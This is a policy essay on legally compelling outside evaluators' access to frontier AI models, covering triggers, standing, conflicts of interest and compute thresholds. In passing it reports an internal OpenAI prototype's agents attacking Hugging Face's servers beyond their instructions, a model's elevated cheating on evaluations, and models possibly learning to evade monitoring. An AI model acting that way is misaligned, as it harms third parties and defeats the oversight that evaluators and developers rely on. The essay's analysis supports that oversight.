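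A right limited to the period before public release would have done much less, because it would not have covered the model that drove most of the attack, an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Two models took part, and 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger of the two sets OpenAI supplied came from the prototype.

The other model was Sol, which METR had already tested before the limited preview began on 26 June. The test gave a relevant warning, as METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. But METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behavior, and it praised the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". The day after METR published this, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. METR had also cautioned that a traditional test before deployment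 could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems.

A right covering internal models would at least have applied to the prototype, but to be useful it would have had to include incident records as well as access to the model. An evaluator who first saw those records on 26 May would have had 46 days before the compromise of Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Seeing them first on 27 June would have left 14 days, and on 5 July only six. OpenAI's own staff had several of these warnings and misjudged them, and an outsider might have done the same. Access would have helped only if the evaluator had recognised the danger and someone had been obliged to respond.

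Anthropic also uses powerful models before releasing them, if it releases them at all. METR's November study linked the company's faster progress to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

### Disclosure or government testing instead

Lawmakers could leave testing to developers and require them to publish more. This would be cheaper than compelling access and would not give outsiders the developers' secrets. OpenAI's technical report shows how much disclosure can reveal, since it covers the warnings in May that were outside METR's investigation. But the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for containing essentially no verbatim model reasoning, which the outside report did include.

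A statute could specify what such a report must contain, but Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Readers of a published report also cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results, so someone with access to the underlying evidence has to check.

The outside evaluator could be a government agency. On 10 November Rep. Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their initial release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing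 so if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

The argument about clearances is strong. A government agency with legal powers would also address harm to outsiders, reluctant developers and competitive pressure just as well as a private evaluator could, and it would not need a developer's invitation. Using private evaluators adds another place from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed the theft of an API key, though that key gave access only to public models.

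The NSA's reviews would concentrate on abilities useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Hugging Face agents had dangerous abilities, but they also exceeded their instructions, and a review of abilities alone could miss that tendency. An intelligence agency would also probably publish little. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility. An agency could offset some of these weaknesses by appointing private experts.

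### When the case for compulsion holds

Compulsion is justified when a model could cause more harm than its developer could pay for and the developer can still refuse a serious test or cut it short. The legal duty to allow testing has to cover models in internal use, or it will miss prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. It must also limit the developer's control over which questions evaluators ask and which findings are published. The law can attach consequences to dangerous results, but it should not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

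The case for compulsion fails if the law mainly covers developers that already offer evaluators more access than it requires, and gives them a reason to offer less. It also fails if a duty tied to release doesn't cover the riskiest models, or if developers can satisfy it by choosing a lenient evaluator.

Private evaluators need a legal right to test models only if public authorities cannot do the testing themselves, even with appointed experts. A public agency with full access, skilled staff and a duty to publish what it safely can would remove most of the need for this right. The United States has no such agency. The European Commission has legal powers and a small evaluation unit, but those powers probably cover only models already on the EU market.

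## Choosing who holds the right and who can enforce it

Legislators who compel access must also decide who can demand it. The right could go to an evaluator hired by the developer, an evaluator assigned by a regulator, an expert acting for a public authority, an independent researcher vetted by an authority, or any body that meets the law's conditions.

| Holder | Who chooses the evaluator | Who decides what to test | Main weakness |
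|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator the developer hires | The developer | The two sides, above any legal minimum | The developer can hire a lenient one |
| An evaluator a regulator assigns | The regulator, from an approved list | The evaluator, within the law's scope | The regulator must know the field well enough to choose |
| An appointed expert | The authority | The authority | Nothing happens until the authority acts |
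| A vetted researcher | The researcher applies and an authority approves | The researcher | Approval takes time |
| Any qualified body | The evaluator itself | The evaluator | Too many evaluators can claim the same model |

An official picks both the assigned evaluator and the appointed expert, but only the assigned evaluator has rights of its own.

Opening the right to any qualified body would make it hardest for developers or officials to keep out an evaluator they found inconvenient. It would also be hard to run. If ten bodies each tested the same model for 20 business days, one after another, testing would take 200 business days, or more than nine months. If they all tested at once, ten teams would have access to an unreleased model. The law would need to limit the number of evaluators per model, and someone would have to choose among them.

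### The company auditor

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* gives a company's auditor a personal right to see its records and question its staff. Under section 499, the auditor can demand whatever information "he thinks necessary" for the audit, which leaves the company little room to argue that a request is excessive. The auditor can also demand information from former employees, UK subsidiaries and anyone who holds the company's books. Section 500 requires the parent company to take every step reasonably open to it to get information from a foreign subsidiary. The main exception is legally privileged material. An AI law would need to reach similarly far, because an engineer who helped train a model may have left, and a developer may keep important records in a subsidiary abroad.

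Section 501 punishes lying much more heavily than delay. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on a material point faces up to two years in prison. Failing to answer promptly carries a fine of at most £1,000 (level 3 on the UK's standard scale), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

Delaying an auditor harms a company mainly because of what the auditor must then report. Under section 498 of the *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor who cannot get all the necessary information must say so in the audit report, and investors and lenders take such a statement seriously. Few people outside the field yet take a similar statement from an AI evaluator as seriously, so an AI law would have to attach a consequence to it, such as holding up the release.

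Section 501 only preserves any existing right to an injunction, so an AI statute should create the right expressly. Otherwise the developer could use up the testing period by arguing about whether the right exists.

The company still chooses its auditor. British law reduces this weakness by letting shareholders vote on the appointment and requiring an auditor who leaves a listed company to state the reasons. A legislature could likewise require any evaluator dropped by a developer to explain its departure to the regulator.

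### The skilled person in financial regulation

UK financial regulators can choose the outside reviewer themselves. Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator can order a firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", or appoint that person directly. If the firm makes the appointment, the regulator must nominate or approve the candidate. The regulator does not have to suspect wrongdoing first.

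The firm must give the skilled person all the help they reasonably require, and so must anyone who has provided the firm with services related to the matter. In AI, that could include the cloud company that hosts a model. LexisNexis' *Reports by skilled persons*, a guidance note for lawyers, says that the two main regulators use the power regularly and that the firm pays.

If the firm refuses to help, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction, but section 166 gives the skilled person no such right. The skilled person has less need of that right because the regulator ordered the report and has its own reasons to want it finished. The regulator can also act on the findings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warns that even a report it commissions purely to diagnose a problem could lead to an investigation or enforcement action.

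The weakness is that a skilled person who suspects a problem cannot start a review. The section also requires only that the person appear to have the necessary skills, and it leaves conflicts of interest to the regulator's judgment.

### Vetted researchers and platform data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can start the process themselves. The Act lets them seek non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines in order to study systemic risks in the EU. The procedure has five steps:

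1. The researcher applies to the national regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, or in the researcher's own country.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The request must also be necessary and proportionate.
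3. If the application succeeds, the regulator in the platform's home country sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.

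The procedure opened on 29 October 2025, and the regulator generally has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application. That is too slow for evaluators who hear about a model two weeks before its release. An AI law could have evaluators vetted in advance, so that an approved evaluator would only need to name the model it wanted to test. Dropping the vetting would be riskier. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) points out that outside access can endanger trade secrets, safeguards against misuse and personal data.

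Platforms have resisted even Article 40(12), the simpler route to public data, and these disputes are the best documented. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier it had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over similar obstacles. The Berlin researchers could sue X themselves because Article 40(12) requires platforms to give access without a regulator's decision, whereas researchers who want non-public data must first persuade the regulator.

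For frontier models, a legislature could combine features of all three laws. A regulator would vet evaluators in advance and assign one or two to each model. Those evaluators would have the auditor's right to demand information and go to court. An evaluator that the regulator did not choose could still apply with its own research question. If an evaluator's finding could block a release, the law would have to respect the constitutional limits on delegating public power to private bodies.

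### A refused evaluator in a US federal court

Suppose Congress entitled accredited evaluators to test each frontier model for 20 business days before release, and let them sue any developer that refused. A non-profit evaluator asks for access five weeks before a release, and the developer refuses. To have standing to sue under the *Lujan* test, the evaluator must show that it suffered an injury, that the refusal caused it, and that a court ruling would likely remedy it.

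The evaluator can easily show that the developer caused its injury by refusing access and, while the model is unreleased, that a judge can remedy it by ordering access. After release, an order to allow testing before release would be pointless. Federal courts can still hear disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties, so the case might continue and settle the rule for the developer's next model, but the evaluator would have lost the chance to test this one before release.

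The injury is much harder to prove. The evaluator would probably start with *FEC v. Akins* (1998). In that case, a group of voters complained to the Federal Election Commission that a lobbying organisation should have registered as a political committee and disclosed its donors and spending. The Commission dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that would have helped them judge candidates and that, in their view, the law required the organisation to publish. An evaluator could argue that it too has lost information a statute entitles it to.

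The developer would reply that the law in *Akins* entitled everyone to the information, while only a few accredited bodies would get access to an unreleased model, and they would have to keep much of what they learned confidential. A drafter could strengthen the comparison with *Akins* by requiring evaluators to publish their main findings, so that refusing them access would also deprive the public of information.

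Later cases make it harder for an evaluator to establish standing. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website had wrongly described a man as married, affluent and holding a graduate degree. The Court wrote that he could not rely on "a bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm," and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider. But it cited *Akins* as a case in which the denial of information was enough of an injury to sue.

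*TransUnion* then showed how strictly the Court would apply this rule. The credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had been sent to businesses had standing, but that the other 6,332 did not, although their files contained the same kind of error. It also rejected some plaintiffs' claim that TransUnion had sent them required information in the wrong format, because they had not shown that they missed any information or suffered any "downstream consequences". An evaluator should therefore be ready to prove what it would have done with the access, such as finishing a report that a client or an agency was waiting for.

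Under *TransUnion*, the harm must also have a close relationship to one that courts have traditionally recognised. The nearest comparison may be a shareholder's right to inspect a company's books, but an outside evaluator, unlike a shareholder, doesn't own part of the company.

Spending money in response to a refusal may not give an evaluator standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's looser rules on the drug mifepristone, saying the rules had forced them to pay for their own studies and public campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the defendant's conduct. An evaluator that was refused access and spent $200,000 testing the public version instead would face the same objection.

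The Court distinguished an older case, *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing group sued a company that had lied to Black apartment-seekers about vacancies. The lies had directly impaired the group's existing counselling service. An evaluator could argue that a refusal directly interferes with its core work of testing models. The developer would respond that it had only declined to help, whereas the company in *Havens* had given out false information.

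Lost income is a safer basis for standing to sue. If the law assigned an evaluator to a model and set a fee of $500,000, a developer's refusal to allow testing would cost the evaluator that fee, and courts have long treated lost money as a concrete injury. A volunteer research group with the same statutory right would lose no income, so its suit might well fail. No US court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

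### What a drafter can do about standing

One solution is to turn the statutory right into a contract by requiring each developer to sign a standard agreement with its assigned evaluator. The agreement would include a fee, a minimum testing period and a right to seek an injunction. If a developer refused to sign, the law could make the standard terms take effect on the day the regulator makes the assignment. The agreement could also send disputes to an arbitrator, who might decide within days and is not bound by the constitutional rules on standing.

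The government can enforce an access duty without showing that a refusal harmed it financially, because it has its own interest in seeing people obey the law. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and to give it unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needed. The state's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the verifier could not sue. If the Attorney General's office was busy or did not want to confront a large employer, a verifier that was refused access would have no remedy beyond its contract.

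A petition can put pressure on an agency that is reluctant to enforce the law. Federal courts usually will not review an agency's decision not to enforce, as the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), but Congress can provide otherwise. The election law at issue in *Akins* lets a complainant go to court if the commission dismisses a complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days. If the court finds that the commission acted contrary to law, the commission has 30 days to comply. If it does not, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly.

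An AI law could copy these steps with much shorter deadlines, since 150 days would outlast almost any testing period. It should also require the regulator to give reasons for denying a petition, because a judge can review a stated reason much more easily than an unexplained denial. The petitioner would still need standing to go to federal court, which is another reason to require public findings.

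State courts offer a way around the problem. The injury requirement comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which binds only federal courts. In his dissent in *TransUnion*, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the ruling would leave state courts to hear such claims. A state legislature could therefore let evaluators sue in state court, and Congress could let them bring federal claims there too. If a developer moved the case to federal court and the evaluator lacked standing, the federal court would normally have to send it back. However, some states require an injury much as federal courts do. Federal preemption of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes could also block a state access law.

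Congress could instead assign evaluators a share of the government's claim. The False Claims Act does this for private citizens who sue companies that defraud the government, and the Supreme Court accepted their standing in 2000. This approach fits access disputes poorly because such suits recover money, which would not get the model tested, and an evaluator that earned a share of the penalties would have a financial interest in reporting refusals. A federal judge in Florida also held in 2024 that these suits unconstitutionally give private people executive power.

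A federal law would probably work best with a standard contract that includes a fee, enforcement by the Attorney General, and a fast petition. The evaluator could then sue over its own loss, and a developer that refused access would still face consequences if that suit failed.

### A refused evaluator in the EU

EU law applies a test that suits evaluators better, which is whether the legislation gives them a right. In *Muñoz v Frumar* (2002), a fruit trader sued a competitor for selling grapes under the wrong variety names, in breach of an EU regulation on quality standards. The Court of Justice held that the trader must be able to enforce the regulation through civil proceedings. If an EU regulation clearly required developers to admit accredited evaluators, a refused evaluator could probably sue in a national court without proving a separate financial loss. It could also ask for an interim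 order, which matters when the release is weeks away.

The evaluator's position is much weaker when the right belongs to the European Commission, as it does under Article 92 of the AI Act. The evaluator could formally ask the Commission to act and, if it did not respond within two months, bring an action for failure to act. A letter declining to intervene could be enough to end the case. An access decision would be addressed to the developer, so the evaluator would also have to show that the missing decision concerned it directly and individually. Finally, it would have to show that the Commission was obliged to act, which is difficult when the law provides that the Commission "may" evaluate a model.

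Under EU competition law, the Commission can decline to investigate a complaint about a cartel, but it must give reasons, and the complainant can challenge them in court. The EU could give accredited evaluators the same status by amending the AI Act's complaint procedure, which now covers only companies that build on a model. The Commission would then have to explain why it was leaving a model untested, though evaluators would still not be guaranteed access.

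### Judging competence

Any law that gives rights to "qualified" evaluators needs a way to identify them. This is harder in AI than in accounting because AI evaluation methods are unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Evaluators also need different skills for different risks. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the center's guidelines for policymakers, which mention expertise in fields from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy and mental health. A single license for all AI evaluation would therefore mean little. A regulator could license evaluators by field, so that a biology group could test whether models help with biological weapons without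 having to show that it can assess cyberattacks.

Licensing rules based only on degrees and years of experience would favor large consultancies over small specialist groups. A practical examination would be fairer. The regulator could give applicants a model with a planted flaw and see who found it. Researchers already train models with hidden flaws to compare ways of detecting them. The regulator would need to update the examination regularly, or applicants would prepare for the previous year's flaws.

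The New York bill would require accredited verifiers to have expertise in corporate compliance as well as in the safety of frontier models. That requirement suits verifiers who check whether a developer followed its own framework. A law that requires testing could drop the compliance requirement, which a small laboratory is unlikely to meet.

### Who pays the evaluator

Like the FRONTIER Act, the New York bill would forbid a developer to make an evaluator's payment depend on the results. This is a sensible minimum, but the evaluator would still have an incentive to please the developer. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and the evaluator hopes to keep the work for five years. A harsh report in the first year cannot reduce that year's fee, but it could cost the evaluator $8 million in later fees.

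According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, could start such a fund with contributions from its founding members.

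A pooled fund would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer. But if the developers ran the fund, they could together cut off money to an evaluator that had annoyed them all. If contributions were voluntary, the fund could also shrink whenever a large contributor left. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid both problems. Section 166 offers a simpler model for a country that already has a regulator, because the regulator can appoint the skilled person and charge the cost to the firm.

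Evaluators can depend on developers for computing power as well as cash, as OpenAI's free computing credits for METR showed. If a developer has to supply computing power, the law should fix the amount in advance so that it does not become a favor.

### Conflicts of interest and revolving doors

Until 2029, the New York bill would let developers choose any verifier as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. From January 2029, they could hire only accredited verifiers. The express ban on financial stakes would then end, perhaps through an oversight, and the bill would rely on an accreditation test of the verifier's "ability to address" conflicts. A verifier could argue that it had addressed a shareholding by disclosing it, so the ban should continue after accreditation begins.

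The bill would also let the state bar a verifier's staff from working for frontier developers for a period after they leave. This would address a real conflict of interest, since developers can pay far more than non-profits, and evaluators who hope to work for them may avoid antagonizing them. But the ban could also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule would bar people only from joining a developer whose models they had recently tested.

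Former developer staff present the opposite problem. They know where to look for flaws, but they may own shares in their old employer or have to judge their own earlier work. A law could require them to sell the shares and bar them from testing models they had helped to build. Rules like these would keep more expertise in the field than excluding whole organisations over past contracts, as the Commission's independence test might.

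According to Reuters, the talks over embedded evaluators covered a possible ban on evaluators working inside two developers at the same time. Developers have reason to want this because it would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator would then depend on a single developer for access and could not compare one company's practices with another's. A law could apply the ban to individual staff and let their organisation send different people to different developers.

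The public letter of September 2026, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked developers to use evaluators that disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. It also asked them to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as the developers' own safety employees. With several groups, one can catch another's mistakes, and a developer gains less by dropping any one of them. Evaluators would benefit from rules that give them more work, so a legislature should treat the letter as expert advice from an interested group and decide for itself how many evaluators each model needs.

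### Protection against retaliation

A developer can punish an evaluator without breaking a contract by declining to renew the work, closing the evaluator's ordinary account or threatening to sue over its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms prohibited much safety testing, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Some policies may have changed since.

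The brief proposes a safe harbor, a rule that protects researchers who test in good faith. A statutory safe harbor would stop a developer from suing researchers or closing their accounts because of the testing. The law would have to define good faith, for example by requiring researchers to report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. An evaluator with a right to test unreleased models would need this protection too, because a developer could otherwise respond to a critical report by cutting off the evaluator's access to its released models.

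Even with a safe harbor, a developer can choose a different evaluator next time. Having a regulator assign evaluators prevents this, because the developer no longer decides whether to rehire them. If developers keep the choice, the law could require any developer that replaces an evaluator within a year of a critical report to give the regulator written reasons.

Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations,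 and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which does not describe what the researchers disclosed, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The former employees warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on colleagues. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff may not know which conversations are safe.

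The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud at public companies. A dismissed employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An AI law could apply the same burdens of proof when an employee is dismissed after speaking to an evaluator.

The law would also have to specify what employees may disclose, because a developer could otherwise call a frank conversation a breach of confidentiality. Under the Companies Act, a company's employees have a legal duty to answer its auditor's questions, so the company can hardly call an honest answer misconduct. A similar duty to answer an accredited evaluator would protect employees better than permission to speak. It would not cover employees who approached the evaluator without being asked, so the statute would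 also need to protect voluntary disclosures.

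## Deciding what triggers the duty

A right to test frontier models needs a rule about which models it covers and when it begins. The natural choice is to cover the dangerous ones, which is roughly what some US senators have proposed. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October 2026 plan for safety standards, testing and audits for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Senate bill under negotiation in September would have applied to models with "the most advanced capabilities". A developer could not tell from either phrase whether its next model would be covered.

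The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it, and testing requires access. Suppose a statute lets evaluators test any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer runs its own tests, concludes that its model cannot do this, and refuses access. The evaluator suspects the tests were poor but would need the model to prove it. A judge would have little evidence besides the developer's results.

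A drafter can tie the duty to a fact that someone can check without testing the model, such as the computing power used in training or the size of the company. The drafter can also tie it to a judgement by the developer or a regulator, or require a short screening test for a broad group of models and let people challenge the result.

### Compute and company size

A compute trigger can apply before the model exists. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model. That would give a regulator months to arrange an evaluation.

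| Measure | Training compute, in operations | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No test |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | For most duties, annual revenue above $500 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
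| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

The US threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold in the EU and in the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, but not in any other measure in the table. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

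Size tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. They are also easy to apply, because revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts. But revenue is a poor trigger for a duty that is supposed to start before release. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but has never sold a product has no revenue, so it would escape most of SB 53. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which applies only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because meeting either test is enough. A law meant to cover a company's first model should therefore apply to companies that meet either test, or use the spending test alone.

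SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates", as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes. Without those words, a large company could avoid the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue.

Congress has not settled on a size test. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, also set a revenue minimum for its lower tier of developers. The FRONTIER Act followed in July with different figures, which may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori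 Trahan was reworking the bill. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI while people do little of the work. Such a duty could depend on what a company does with its models, regardless of the models' size.

### Why compute drifts away from capability

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years. Soon afterwards, an equally capable model would fall below the US threshold, and the duty would not apply to it even though it had the same dangerous abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) therefore argues that compute should set a floor and that tests of dangerous capabilities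 should decide which systems face the strictest controls.

This makes the power to lower a threshold important. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but may only raise them. More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but doing so would take a new act of Congress. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution before it takes effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later.

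An agency that could lower the threshold freely could extend the law to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. A reasonable compromise would let the agency lower the threshold only after publishing evidence that models below it had become dangerous, and would let Congress overturn the change.

Further training also weakens the link between compute and capability. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold if the developer later added 2 × 10^25. This closes a loophole, but some important changes use almost no computation. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

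Computation at the time of use does not count towards these thresholds. A model may solve harder problems if it can reason for longer, and a developer can run hundreds of copies together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. Two models with the same amount of training computation can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how much computing power their users can afford.

A capability trigger handles these changes better and excludes large models that cannot do much harm. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) makes this point about the cyber benchmark in President Trump's June executive order. Small models fall below that benchmark for now. If one learned to find and exploit software flaws on its own, the benchmark could cover it without any change in the law, though someone would still have to run the test.

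### The developer's own declaration

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. The developers describe these thresholds in words, so test scores alone do not settle whether a model has reached one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, defined its "Critical" cyber threshold roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's staff must decide how many systems count as "many" and whether success in a test environment would carry over to real systems.

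US bills set numerical thresholds for harm, which is easier to define than ability. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's draft bill uses similar figures for blocking a model, according to Baker Botts. But tests don't measure these harms directly. An evaluator that watches a model complete 60% of its attack exercises still has to estimate what a criminal could do with it.

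On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The announcement is fairly credible because the designation restricted OpenAI's own product. An outsider might still have objected that it came too late, since OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Evaluators would have had two days before the release began if a statute gave them access once a developer concluded that its model had reached a level, and 27 days if it gave them access once the developer could not rule the level out.

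The same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its level for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its level for novel ones. This may well be correct, but it is harder to take on trust because Anthropic wrote the definitions, applied them and would have faced a heavier burden if the model had reached CB-2.

Hardly anyone had the legal power to contest either judgement. An evaluator with access could publish its disagreement if its contract allowed, as METR did in November over a different Anthropic threshold, but Anthropic did not have to reclassify anything as a result. California's Attorney General can act if a developer breaks its published framework, but a developer that interprets the framework's vague wording in its own favour may not have broken it.

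The FRONTIER Act would change this only a little. Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds and assess their models against them. The bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in the report that accompanies a new model, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would probably carry no penalty. An IVO could criticise the threshold or the assessment, but that would not by itself put the model at a higher level.

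The federal government has other ways to overrule a developer. In June it limited the use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic objected, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The government used an export control order, and the models were unavailable for nineteen days. A power like this lets officials act on a disagreement about risk without a published threshold that anyone could argue about.

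A developer's declaration is still useful if it can only extend the duty. When a developer says that its model has reached a dangerous level, or that it cannot rule this out, evaluators should get access at once. When it says that the model is below that level, the statute should still let another trigger apply. Otherwise the developer could use its own test results to avoid outside testing. One drawback is that developers might word their frameworks more cautiously if a declaration had legal consequences. The law could limit this by setting the levels itself and requiring a senior officer to sign the assessment.

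### Designation by a regulator

Besides designating models below the compute line, the European Commission can exempt some above it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The compute figure is therefore a presumption. This is a good rule to copy because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

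However, designation does not remove the need for access. The Commission can probably test a model only after it enters the EU market, so it would have to base any earlier designation on documents, public benchmarks and whatever the developer agrees to show.

In the US system, a model's classification depends on a test. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government to classify a model that is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't ask for a classification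 won't learn whether its model is covered.

The NSA has reason to want to see more models than it will eventually cover. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the agency's ambition in August. It did not say which companies were taking part.

If the benchmark were not secret, developers could train their models on its tasks, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the US government can detect. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts the point about adversaries but objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The White House has kept even the surrounding procedure secret. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reports that the White House announced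 the framework had met its 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes classified tests for AI models alongside a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that officials would update. A developer would know when it had to submit a model but could not prepare for the test questions. Export controls have long worked in a similar way. Public figures, such as the length of an encryption key, determine when companies need a review, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

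### A two-stage trigger

A statute could make De Mooy's idea compulsory. Every model above a public compute threshold would undergo a short screening test, and only those it flagged would face a full evaluation. This resolves the circularity, because access for screening depends on the model's compute, which the developer already knows. It works only if the screening is brief enough to impose on models that turn out to be harmless.

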